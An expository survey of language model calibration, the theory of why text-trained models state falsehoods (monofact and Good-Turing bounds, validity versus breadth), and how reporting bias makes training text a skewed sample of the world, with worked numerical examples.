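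Questions about misconceptions are different because test writers look for common false answers. Of the 1,000 questions with a 70 to 30 split, the majority is wrong on 300. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.70 is perfectly world-calibrated on the full set. On a new test made from only those 300 questions, the model still gives the majority answer 0.70, but that answer is never right. On the other 700, the model is underconfident because the majority answer is always right.

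Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a class of questions, not of a single answer. The 0.70 for yes in the running example is a poor guide to the truth, but whether it counts as calibrated depends on which other questions are grouped with it.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on several sets of questions at once if it can tell which set a question belongs to. One such set could be questions that invite a misconception. But when the training loss comes from text, recognising these questions helps the model match how often people repeat the misconception, so it may not lower its confidence on them and can remain just as wrong.

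Wagner and Abend approach the same problem by asking what writers would have to do for text frequencies to equal the probabilities of events. If the writers saw what happened, they must always report it faithfully. If they did not, they must hold correct beliefs and write in proportion to them. People rarely write in proportion to their beliefs. If 100 writers each had to predict a toss of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, all of them would do best to write "heads". A model that matched their text would give heads a probability of 100%, although none of the writers was misinformed.

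### Whether a careful reader is calibrated

The rational reader's posterior given the text is world-calibrated if the reader's prior assumptions match how facts and documents actually arise. The posterior then equals the fraction of claims that are true among all cases with the same evidence, so among claims with posterior z, a fraction z are true.

Suppose that three documents answer each of many yes-or-no questions, yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each author independently has a 60% chance of being right. When all three agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5³, or 3.375 to one, a probability of 0.77. When they split two to one, the majority is right with probability 0.60. A reader who uses these probabilities as confidence in the majority answer will be calibrated. That answer's share of the documents is 1.00 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so a model that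 matched the text would be overconfident in both.

Suppose the second and third authors always copy the first. All three documents agree on every question, and they are right 60% of the time. A reader who still assumes independence gives the shared answer a probability of 0.77 and is no longer calibrated. This reader could discover the mistake from the text alone, because three independent authors would disagree on 72% of questions rather than none.

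A mistaken assumption about how reliable the authors are can be impossible to detect in this way. Suppose the questions concern popular misconceptions, and each author independently has only a 40% chance of being right. Unanimous documents are then right only 23% of the time, but the reader still gives their answer a probability of 0.77. The documents agree exactly as often as they would if each author were right 60% of the time, so only outside evidence or a better prior could reveal the error.

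Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome in turn must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. This certainty is based on the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster with a bad prior has it too.

### Base models on questions with known answers

The study by Nakkiran and colleagues provides the most extensive evidence on base models. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the same meaning, and they call a model semantically calibrated when this confidence matches its accuracy. They used four sets of questions: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions that other researchers had chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (SimpleQA). For each set they took up to 10,000 questions, showed the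 model five worked examples, and sampled 50 answers per question. They ran more than 650 evaluations, varying the model and the style of answer.

Base models were well calibrated on short answers regardless of size, with models of a billion parameters or fewer doing about as well as large ones. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The SimpleQA result suggests that difficult questions do not by themselves make a model poorly calibrated. A model can be unsure of its answer to a hard question, but a misconception gives it a reason to be confident in a false answer.

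The study proposes that training removes errors in confidence that are easy to correct, and it fully proves one step of this explanation. For any way of grouping answers, a model's confidence in the group it assigns the highest probability matches its accuracy if and only if no systematic change to that confidence would lower its loss. The other steps are conjectures with partial support, including Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that such corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed.

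They tested this idea on arithmetic problems by training small add-ons for five base models to make this prediction. The models were better calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The theory also explains why base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. They could not predict the final answer before working it out. On the school arithmetic problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but a sizeable minority of samples disagreed with it.

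These measurements concern the world target, because they check answers against a key, whereas the explanation concerns the text target, because the loss it relies on depends on what the text contains. The theory connects the two only if the test questions are "in-distribution", meaning that the model behaves as if it had trained on these questions and their keyed answers. In effect, this assumes that the answers to such questions in the text roughly match the key. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, as a set that violates this requirement and on which miscalibration would be consistent with their theory. The study is therefore strong evidence that the two targets agree on ordinary questions, but it gives no reason to expect agreement where most writers are wrong.

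### Long passages

Base models follow the text less closely when they write long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, which is the average of −log p̂ on passages the model generates, with the same average on passages that people wrote. The two are equal if p̂ = p. The paper tests four families of models, with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer code.

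The models' entropy was too high and rose as the passages grew longer, because small errors led to unfamiliar contexts and then to further errors. Larger models did only slightly better on prose. Cao and colleagues found a range of scaling exponents for prose that includes −0.10. If the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to that power, reducing it to a tenth takes 10 billion times as much data. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy, making it too low in the largest models. It also made the models worse at predicting human text.

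All of this concerns the text target alone, so a passage full of falsehoods would count as much as an accurate one. The results for short answers may not hold for longer text, since a model may be well calibrated on a one-word reply and still drift from the text distribution over several paragraphs.

### What post-training changes

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They measure calibration against truth about the world, comparing GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The points lay close to the diagonal line of perfect calibration before reinforcement learning, but not after. Kalai and Vempala reprint the graphs to support their argument about text, but note that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the property they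 define.

Calibration could also differ greatly between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time. These figures also measure calibration against facts about the world.

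Later studies found the same deterioration on open-ended questions. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. On TriviaQA, post-trained versions of three open model families were all more overconfident than their base models. They then had each base model score the answers its post-trained version wrote. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.53 to 0.30 on SQuAD, another set of factual questions. A base model's probabilities can therefore be much better calibrated than those of its post-trained version and still be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

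The type of post-training seems to matter, though the studies disagree about how much. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained on demonstrations, with the same kind of loss as in pre-training, remained fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences between answers became much less so. Their theory implies this result, because training on preferences no longer minimises −log p̂. But Tan and colleagues found that every kind of post-training they examined in the Olmo2 family damaged calibration. The two teams measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, since average token probability also depends on how predictable the wording is.

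The format of a conversation may also contribute to miscalibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. The attribution doesn't change whether the answer is true, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong as a probability of truth.

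Wagner and Abend object to calling any of this a failure, since a model trained to give the best answer should concentrate its probability on that answer. They consider it a category error to call the model's token probabilities overconfident, because those probabilities were never meant to equal the chance of being correct. Their objection is sound for a model that only has to choose an answer, but it does not help a user who needs to know how far to trust that answer. It also does not apply when a model states a probability in words or figures.

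### Stated probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) recounts earlier research on the probabilities that instruction-tuned models state. These were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities but still tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and graded their stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models did not always improve on older ones, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence correctly. Two models beat the human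 tester. The test concerns calibration against truth about the world, but its ranking mixes calibration with accuracy because the Brier score depends on both.

Results on harder questions are much worse. *BAS* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error of five models on SimpleQA was typically between 60% and 90%. The error fell to a few per cent after the researchers fitted a curve that converts reported confidence into observed accuracy. Base models in the study by Nakkiran and colleagues were well calibrated on the same questions, so good calibration on them is possible.

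Fitting such a curve requires questions with known answers, so it adds information about the world that the model's probabilities lack. The curve also works only for questions like the ones used to fit it. A curve fitted on trivia might turn a reported 95% into a well-calibrated 40% for other trivia questions but still leave the model far too confident about a popular misconception.

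## Why a model trained on error-free text still states falsehoods

A base model would probably still state falsehoods even if developers could remove every false sentence from its training text. The text would leave out many facts, and the model would still learn to make the kinds of statements the text contains, including about people and events it had no information about.

Kalai and Vempala made this argument precise for an idealised, unchanging world in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. Their argument has four premises:

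- The training text is a limited sample, so it omits some of the true statements that occur in text of that kind.
- Some facts follow no pattern. If the training text never gives a woman's birthday, other people's birthdays do not help to work it out.
- False alternatives far outnumber true ones. Ignoring leap years, there are 364 wrong dates for every correct birthday.
- The model is text-calibrated.

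Suppose one in five of the birthday statements people write is about someone the training text never mentions. About a fifth of the birthday statements a text-calibrated model generates should then also be statements that are not in its training text. The model has no way to pick the right dates, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

### Estimating what the sample leaves out

The size of this effect depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the text distribution is absent from the sample. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the sample alone by counting the facts that appear exactly once, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

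Suppose a collection contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people it mentions only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 200/1,000, or 20%. This is because a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being about somebody who does not appear in the other 999. The removed statement came from the same source as the rest, so it can stand in for a new statement that arrives after 999 others.

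The algebra confirms this. If a fact y has probability p(y) in the text, the chance that one particular statement out of n gives that fact and none of the others does is

p(y) × (1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the probability that none of the first n − 1 statements contains the fact and the nth does. Summed over all facts, this probability is therefore both the expected Good-Turing estimate from n statements and the expected missing mass after n − 1.

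An estimate from 1,000 statements has at least a 95% chance of being within about 16 percentage points of the true missing mass, under a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use. With a million statements, the margin is about half a percentage point.

The number of people mentioned only once, here 200, gives an estimate of how often text of this kind will mention somebody new. The predicted errors concern those new people, not necessarily the 200, since a model may memorise a birthday from a single mention.

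### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once in the training text a monofact, and the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, n, is the monofact rate. Their simplest bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

The monofact rate is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, and miscalibration is the model's distance from text calibration, as defined in the previous section. The number s measures how rare true statements are, with at least eˢ false possibilities for each true one. The final term allows for error in the estimate. For 99% confidence, γ is 0.01, and the last two terms become 300e⁻ˢ and about 6.2/√n. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different constants, which do not agree with each other.)

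For example, a model might be trained on a million statements about who ate what, where and when. If 20% of them are monofacts, there are a million false possibilities for every true one, and the model is perfectly text-calibrated, then the bound is 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.0062, so more than 19% of the statements the model generates are false.

The same formula is useless for birthdays. With only 364 wrong dates for each right one, the term 300e⁻ˢ is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. The conclusion for birthdays depends on the later theorem described below.

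No general lower bound on the hallucination rate of text-calibrated models could be much higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala show this with a program that usually repeats a fact from its training text but, with a probability equal to the monofact rate, picks an unseen possibility at random. The program would be a terrible language model, but it is close to text-calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

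### Generating and recognising valid statements

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues derived a more general result by comparing the task of writing valid statements with that of recognising them. Their comparison uses a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the text and half are falsehoods drawn at random from a list of all plausible ones. A program called a classifier must label each item as valid or false. Any language model can be used as the classifier by labelling as valid every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

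The version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 states the main theorem as follows. For any error-free text distribution and any language model,

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the fraction of test items that the classifier labels wrongly. The subscript stands for "is it valid?"
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.
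- δ is the miscalibration at a single threshold, as in the previous section. Here it is the gap between the shares of the model's output and of the text that the classifier accepts.

The proof considers the statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the falsehoods it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Below the threshold, the mistakes are the valid statements that the classifier rejects. Suppose these make up a share b of the text, and therefore b/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, statements below the threshold make up at least b − δ of the model's output. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of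 the output below the threshold, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Suppose a model correctly reproduces every birthday in its training text, and 20% of the birthday statements in natural text concern people who are not in that training text. The model generates statements about such people 20% of the time and picks their dates at random. If there are enough such people, each of these statements has a probability below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true ones. These true statements make up 20% of the natural text and 10% of the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.10. The model is calibrated at the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.20 − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

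A related theorem in the same paper covers questions that users put to a model, and text in which "I don't know" sometimes appears as a valid answer. For N training examples, it holds with 99% probability that

err ≥ monofact rate − 2/|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the monofact rate leaves out examples answered with "I don't know". For birthdays the second term is only 2/364. With 100 million examples, a monofact rate of 20% and δ = 0, the model gives a false answer at least 18% of the time. Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't remove the problem, although the theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text does.

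### Calibration without fidelity

A model that copied the text distribution perfectly, with p̂ = p, would never state a falsehood, because error-free text contains none. It would give each unmentioned person's true birthday the right probability and every false date zero probability. No finite sample contains the information needed to do this. A model can get the total probability for unmentioned people right without any information about their individual birthdays, and text calibration requires little more than the right totals. The predicted errors therefore come from a model that is text-calibrated but lacks full fidelity to the text.

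*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of student notes on a lecture Kalai gave in March 2026, checks the theorem against models that never err. One is the perfect copy, and another replies "I don't know" to everything. Used as a classifier, the second model rejects nearly every valid statement, so 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ is close to 1. But if "I don't know" is rare in the text, δ is also close to 1, and the bound is about zero.

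A third model repeats valid statements at random. The notes give it a δ of zero, which assumes that its training text contains every valid statement. If the training text is only a sample, with a missing mass of 20%, the repeated statements make up all of the model's output but only 80% of natural text, so δ is 0.20, which cancels the predicted error. The model avoids falsehoods by never writing about anyone new, so it is no longer text-calibrated.

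Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, those that post-training has made behave as intended, should not hallucinate and so "should be poorly calibrated". They mean poorly calibrated to the text. Suppose an assistant correctly states the birthdays it has learned and answers "I don't know" for everyone else, whereas the text always gives a date. With a missing mass of 20%, "I don't know" makes up 20% of the assistant's answers and none of the text, so δ is 0.20 and the theorem permits an error rate of zero. If the assistant is certain of every date it gives, it is still perfectly world-calibrated, because all those dates are right. An assistant that gave each possible date for an unmentioned person a 1 in 365 chance would also be well calibrated, if birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why post-training would make a model's confidence a worse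 guide to the truth, as it did for GPT-4.

Giving up text calibration does not by itself prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the premises that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop calibration. They prove that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly give some to falsehoods. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, each unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements therefore mostly covers false ones, and one that concentrates on a few has almost certainly picked false ones. A larger training text doesn't help as long as true statements remain a tiny fraction of the unseen ones.

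In both this proof and the 2024 one, a "fact" is a statement that the source of the text could contain, so a true statement that nobody would ever write counts as a hallucination. The text distribution does not cover everything true, and the proofs are about the world only to the extent that it does.

### Experiments on the bound

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, reports the first experiments on how monofacts, calibration and falsehoods are related. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A false record might give the wrong director for a real film. As the researchers raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose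 roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows this share to be lower than the monofact rate because the models also became less text-calibrated as monofacts became more common.

This fits the theory, but a bigram model also errs because it cannot store a whole record. Models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less but showed the same relationship between the three quantities.

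Miao and Kearns then trained four small models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. In a T5-Small run with a monofact rate of 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by about 40% and the model became less text-calibrated, as the theory would suggest. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Ordinary training kept improving accuracy slowly but left hallucination high.

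In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples both early and late helped none of the models. The bound does not predict these differences because it only sets a minimum on errors. The researchers also warn that a model may bring up repeated facts too often. The results support a link between rare facts and hallucination, but they do not provide a reliable way to reduce it. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the researchers tested, reviewed the paper.

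### Where the premises fail

For facts that the training text repeats, such as the capitals of countries, the monofact rate is close to zero and the bounds give no reason to expect errors. Kalai and Vempala expected the same of references to books and articles, because authors, publishers and indexes all list them. Yet models became notorious for inventing references, probably because they store facts less reliably than a database built from the same training text would.

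Monofacts may be common even in very large collections, because developers remove duplicate documents and because sources such as local obituaries and minutes of public meetings contain details that nobody repeats elsewhere. In many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

The 2024 bounds also exclude systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. It can still get such facts wrong for other reasons, which the theorem about recognising validity covers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, perhaps because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word in its reasoning and found the single D. The two models probably had similar training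 data, so DeepSeek-V3's error seems to come from how it worked rather than from missing facts.

The trigram model is an extreme case. It predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "out of" it cannot use the "She" or "He" several words earlier to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". On an even mixture of the two sentences, any trigram model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

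Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, weakens the premise that the model has only its training sample. A search that finds a person's birthday in a public record removes the need to guess. Retrieval doesn't help if no accessible source gives the date, and it may not help with a counting error.

Kalai and Vempala's least realistic premise, which they call regularity, is that unseen facts follow no pattern. In its strict form, every statement outside the training text is equally likely to be true. They also prove a version that allows some statements to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average, which multiplies the term 3e⁻ˢ/γ by r. If many people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound is useless. A model could also learn those habits and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that documents containing several facts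 might lower the error rate too.

Strict regularity also rules out discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that it leaves almost no probability for true statements that a model has not read. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the evidence makes plausible but does not settle. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model that states them will make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood, or nine if the chance is 90%.

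The researchers tested this theory on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In one task, a model received a set of chemical elements and some desired properties, and had to propose the exact formula of a material. The test formulas entered a public database after the date of the training data. The monofact rate varied from 0% to 100%, while the number of training examples stayed the same. Both models found more of the new materials as the rate rose. The same was true of a task about editing DNA sequences.

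On unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct and more incorrect formulas as the monofact rate rose. When it was trained on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error increased with the monofact rate, but its discoveries no longer did. These results suggest that the errors and the discoveries both come from the model's tendency to go beyond its training examples. However, the test is looser than the theorems. A monofact in the materials task was a combination of elements that appeared once, not a single statement, and a proposal counted as a discovery only if it matched the recorded formula exactly.

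### Validity and breadth

In another line of theory, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study whether a program can go beyond its examples without making errors. In the game described in *Language Generation in the Limit*, an opponent secretly chooses a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates. A language here is any infinite set of valid strings, and it could be a set of true statements. The opponent reveals its strings one at a time. From some point on, the program must produce only valid strings that the opponent has not yet revealed, and nobody ever tells it whether its answers are right.

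Mark Gold showed in 1967 that the program generally cannot work out which language the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still always learn to produce valid strings. For example, suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the opponent has revealed 12, 24 and 60. The program can safely answer with any other multiple of 12, because those numbers belong to every candidate that contains all three examples. If the true language is the multiples of 3, the program is always right but misses three-quarters of the valid numbers.

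In this illustration, the program could eventually identify the language from further examples. With harder lists, it may never identify the language with certainty, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may have to keep narrowing its output to remain valid. They call this a tension between validity and breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that validity and breadth are incompatible in most cases if breadth means covering every unseen valid string. Their result applies to a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, but it assumes that the model learns only from valid examples. A model that also receives examples labelled as invalid can achieve both validity and full breadth for any list of candidates. Pre-training on error-free text provides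 no such examples, but post-training can provide them by telling a model which of its answers are wrong.

The conflict is much milder if the model only has to cover part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive share of the language. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), later work showed that this share can always be at least one half, which is the best possible guarantee. That figure is an average over the whole language, so particular regions can still have gaps. Allowing errors does not always increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of languages for which the share stays at zero at any hallucination rate.

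These results concern what is possible after unlimited examples, so they do not predict how often an actual model will err. They do help explain why text calibration is so demanding. Das and Srivastava note that a perfectly text-calibrated model must give some probability to every true statement the text could contain, including those absent from its training data. A model that is allowed to leave out some subjects does not have to meet this requirement of full breadth.

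### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several writers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. In one sense this is trivially true of most models, because they give at least a tiny probability to every string of words, including false ones. Kalai and Vempala therefore studied how often models hallucinate, and wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

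Kalai and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2025, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers stored questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", does well-formed sums, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it is a very poor predictor of text, so the theorem does not imply that it must make errors. Das and Srivastava's result does not apply to it either, because it states no arbitrary fact that it has not stored, and the answers to its sums follow from rules.

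The counterexample refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate. But it is much less useful than an assistant that can discuss any subject, and it does not show how low such an assistant's error rate could be. That rate depends largely on whether the assistant can distinguish facts it has learned from ones it would be inventing, and on whether its developers reward it for answering "I don't know" instead of inventing them. Tests that give no credit for that answer encourage guessing.

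Even for base models, errors are inevitable only if the premises hold. A base model trained only on facts that recur many times, such as the capitals of countries, could be text-calibrated and make no errors. But general training text includes obituaries, meeting notes and accounts of what people had for lunch, and a base model that imitates it closely will write similar texts with invented details.

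## Why text is a biased sample of the facts

In the previous section, a base model stated falsehoods because its training text was only a sample. A larger sample would fill some of the gaps, but a sample of any size reflects what people choose to write about.

Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green. Readers can assume that a banana is yellow, so writers mention the colour of only one yellow banana in 100, compared with one green banana in 10. For every 1,000 bananas, the text then contains nine mentions of yellow ones and ten of green ones. Every mention is accurate, but only 47% describe yellow bananas. Chance would typically move this figure by about five percentage points in a random sample of 100 mentions, and by about 0.05 points in a sample of a million. More text therefore tends to bring the estimate closer to 47%, not to the correct figure of 90%.

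A model that matched this text perfectly would write about green bananas slightly more often than yellow ones. Every sentence it wrote could still be true, but it would be a mistake to treat its probabilities as estimates of how often things happen.

### How text departs from the world

Reporting bias is the tendency of people to write about what is notable and leave out what is ordinary. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) attributes it to two habits. Speakers try to give as much information as their listeners need and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They also prefer subjects that interest people. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. Even rare events go unreported if they are uninteresting, so hardly anyone mentions a scratch on somebody's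 left arm, however unusual it is. The pattern also differs between encyclopedias, novels and sports pages, so no single correction would work for all of them.

Copying gives some claims extra weight, as when 70 documents repeat one article. Gordon and Van Durme describe the effect on Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext incorrectly parsed the film title *True Lies* as an ordinary phrase, so repeated mentions of the film led it to extract the claim that lies may be true. In an evaluation of 480 claims, those extracted at least twice seemed more acceptable than those extracted once, but further repetition made little difference.

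Many writers are either not trying to describe the world or trying to change what readers think of it. Knext extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and that the Sun may revolve around the Earth 126 times. Some of the 126 could have come from fantasy or inaccurate writing, and others may be denials that the program misread. People who campaign for a claim also have more reason to keep writing about it than people who consider the matter settled. If a false claim becomes common enough in text, a language model can learn to repeat it. TruthfulQA tests for these errors, which are called imitative falsehoods. Fiction can still be good evidence about ordinary life, because a realistic novel shows how people behave even though its characters never existed.

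Other statements were true when written but have since become false. Gordon and Van Durme point out that many sentences naming George Bush as US president remained in circulation after Barack Obama took office. Suppose that writers correctly name the current holder of a post 1,000 times a month. If one person held it for eight years and a successor has held it for one, the successor's name appears in only one-ninth of the sentences, and it will take another seven years to reach half. Adding digitised newspapers from the earlier period would make each name's share of the text a worse guide to who holds the post now.

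Finally, some people write much more than others, and writers cover some people more than others. Links posted by Reddit users determined which web pages went into the training text of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) reports that half of Reddit's traffic came from the United States and another 7% each from Canada and the United Kingdom. Traffic is only a rough measure of who posts, but it suggests that a few countries supplied most of the links. The paper also cites a finding that, in one collection of news and web text, mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

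### The cost of selection

A formula from survey statistics shows how much damage selection can do. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population in which some members are recorded and others are not, and compares the average among the recorded members with the average for everyone:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- f is the fraction of the population that is recorded.
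- σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the whole population.
- ρ is the correlation, across the population, between being recorded and the value of the quantity. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

To derive the formula, let R be 1 for a recorded member and 0 for anyone else, and let G be the quantity of interest. The sample mean is the population average of RG divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives the formula, which is exact and requires no assumption about how members came to be recorded.

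In the banana example, writers record 19 bananas in 1,000, so f is 0.019 and the middle term is 7.2. The standard deviation is 0.30 and ρ is −0.20. The product of the three terms is −0.43, the difference between 47% and 90%. This error is larger than the typical error from looking at one randomly chosen banana, which is 0.30.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls from the final weeks might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of all voters supported Donald Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters answered the polls compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation ρ is then about −0.005, close to the value Meng estimated from a large online survey of that election. The middle term is √99, or 9.95, and σ is 0.5, so the error is

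−0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = −0.025

The polls would show Trump with 47.5% instead of 50%, an error of 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size, √(0.25/400) = 0.025. By this measure, 2.3 million biased responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. A pollster who treated the biased responses as random would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points, far smaller than the actual error.

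Doubling both response rates would double the number of responses and leave the error at 2.5 points. If ρ stayed the same, the error would shrink as f grew, but very slowly. With ρ at 0.05, even recording half of the population, about 115 million voters, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random responses.

This formula applies to text only by analogy, and the analogy fits some questions better than others. Voters can be listed, and each one either answers or does not. Nobody has a list of all events or facts, so f and ρ cannot be measured for most subjects. Text can also mention one event thousands of times. Meng's version of the formula for weighted averages could use the number of mentions as a weight, but it still assumes that the recorded values are correct, and lies, fiction and outdated statements violate that assumption.

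The formula also concerns averages, such as the share of bananas that are yellow, and doesn't directly apply to a single fact such as the capital of Australia. It describes the error in a simple count of the text. A language model's error may be smaller or larger, because a model does more than average its sources. It might learn from a gardening guide that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, and from a shop's website that people buy them yellow.

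### Events and colours

Gordon and Van Durme used counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, while "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" together appeared 1.9 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". In similar phrases about body parts, writers mentioned heads 400 times as often as spleens, although nearly everyone has one of each.

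Their figures for accidents can be set against official statistics. The last column divides the number of mentions by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include crashes in other years, other countries and fiction, so the last column is only a rough guide. But those extra mentions could hardly explain why the figure for aeroplanes is about 18,000 times the figure for cars.

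A language model could in principle do better than these counts by combining information from many contexts. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this for 20 things that people do or undergo. They used US statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime, then compared the estimates with web counts and with the scores that three models gave to words completing sentences such as "The person is". Breathing should account for 24% of the total, but its share was 0.4% in the web counts and, for two of the models, 0.8% (RoBERTa) and 2.0% (BERT). Being murdered should account for almost none of the total, but its share was 3.0% in the web counts, 7.9% for RoBERTa and 5.2% for BERT.

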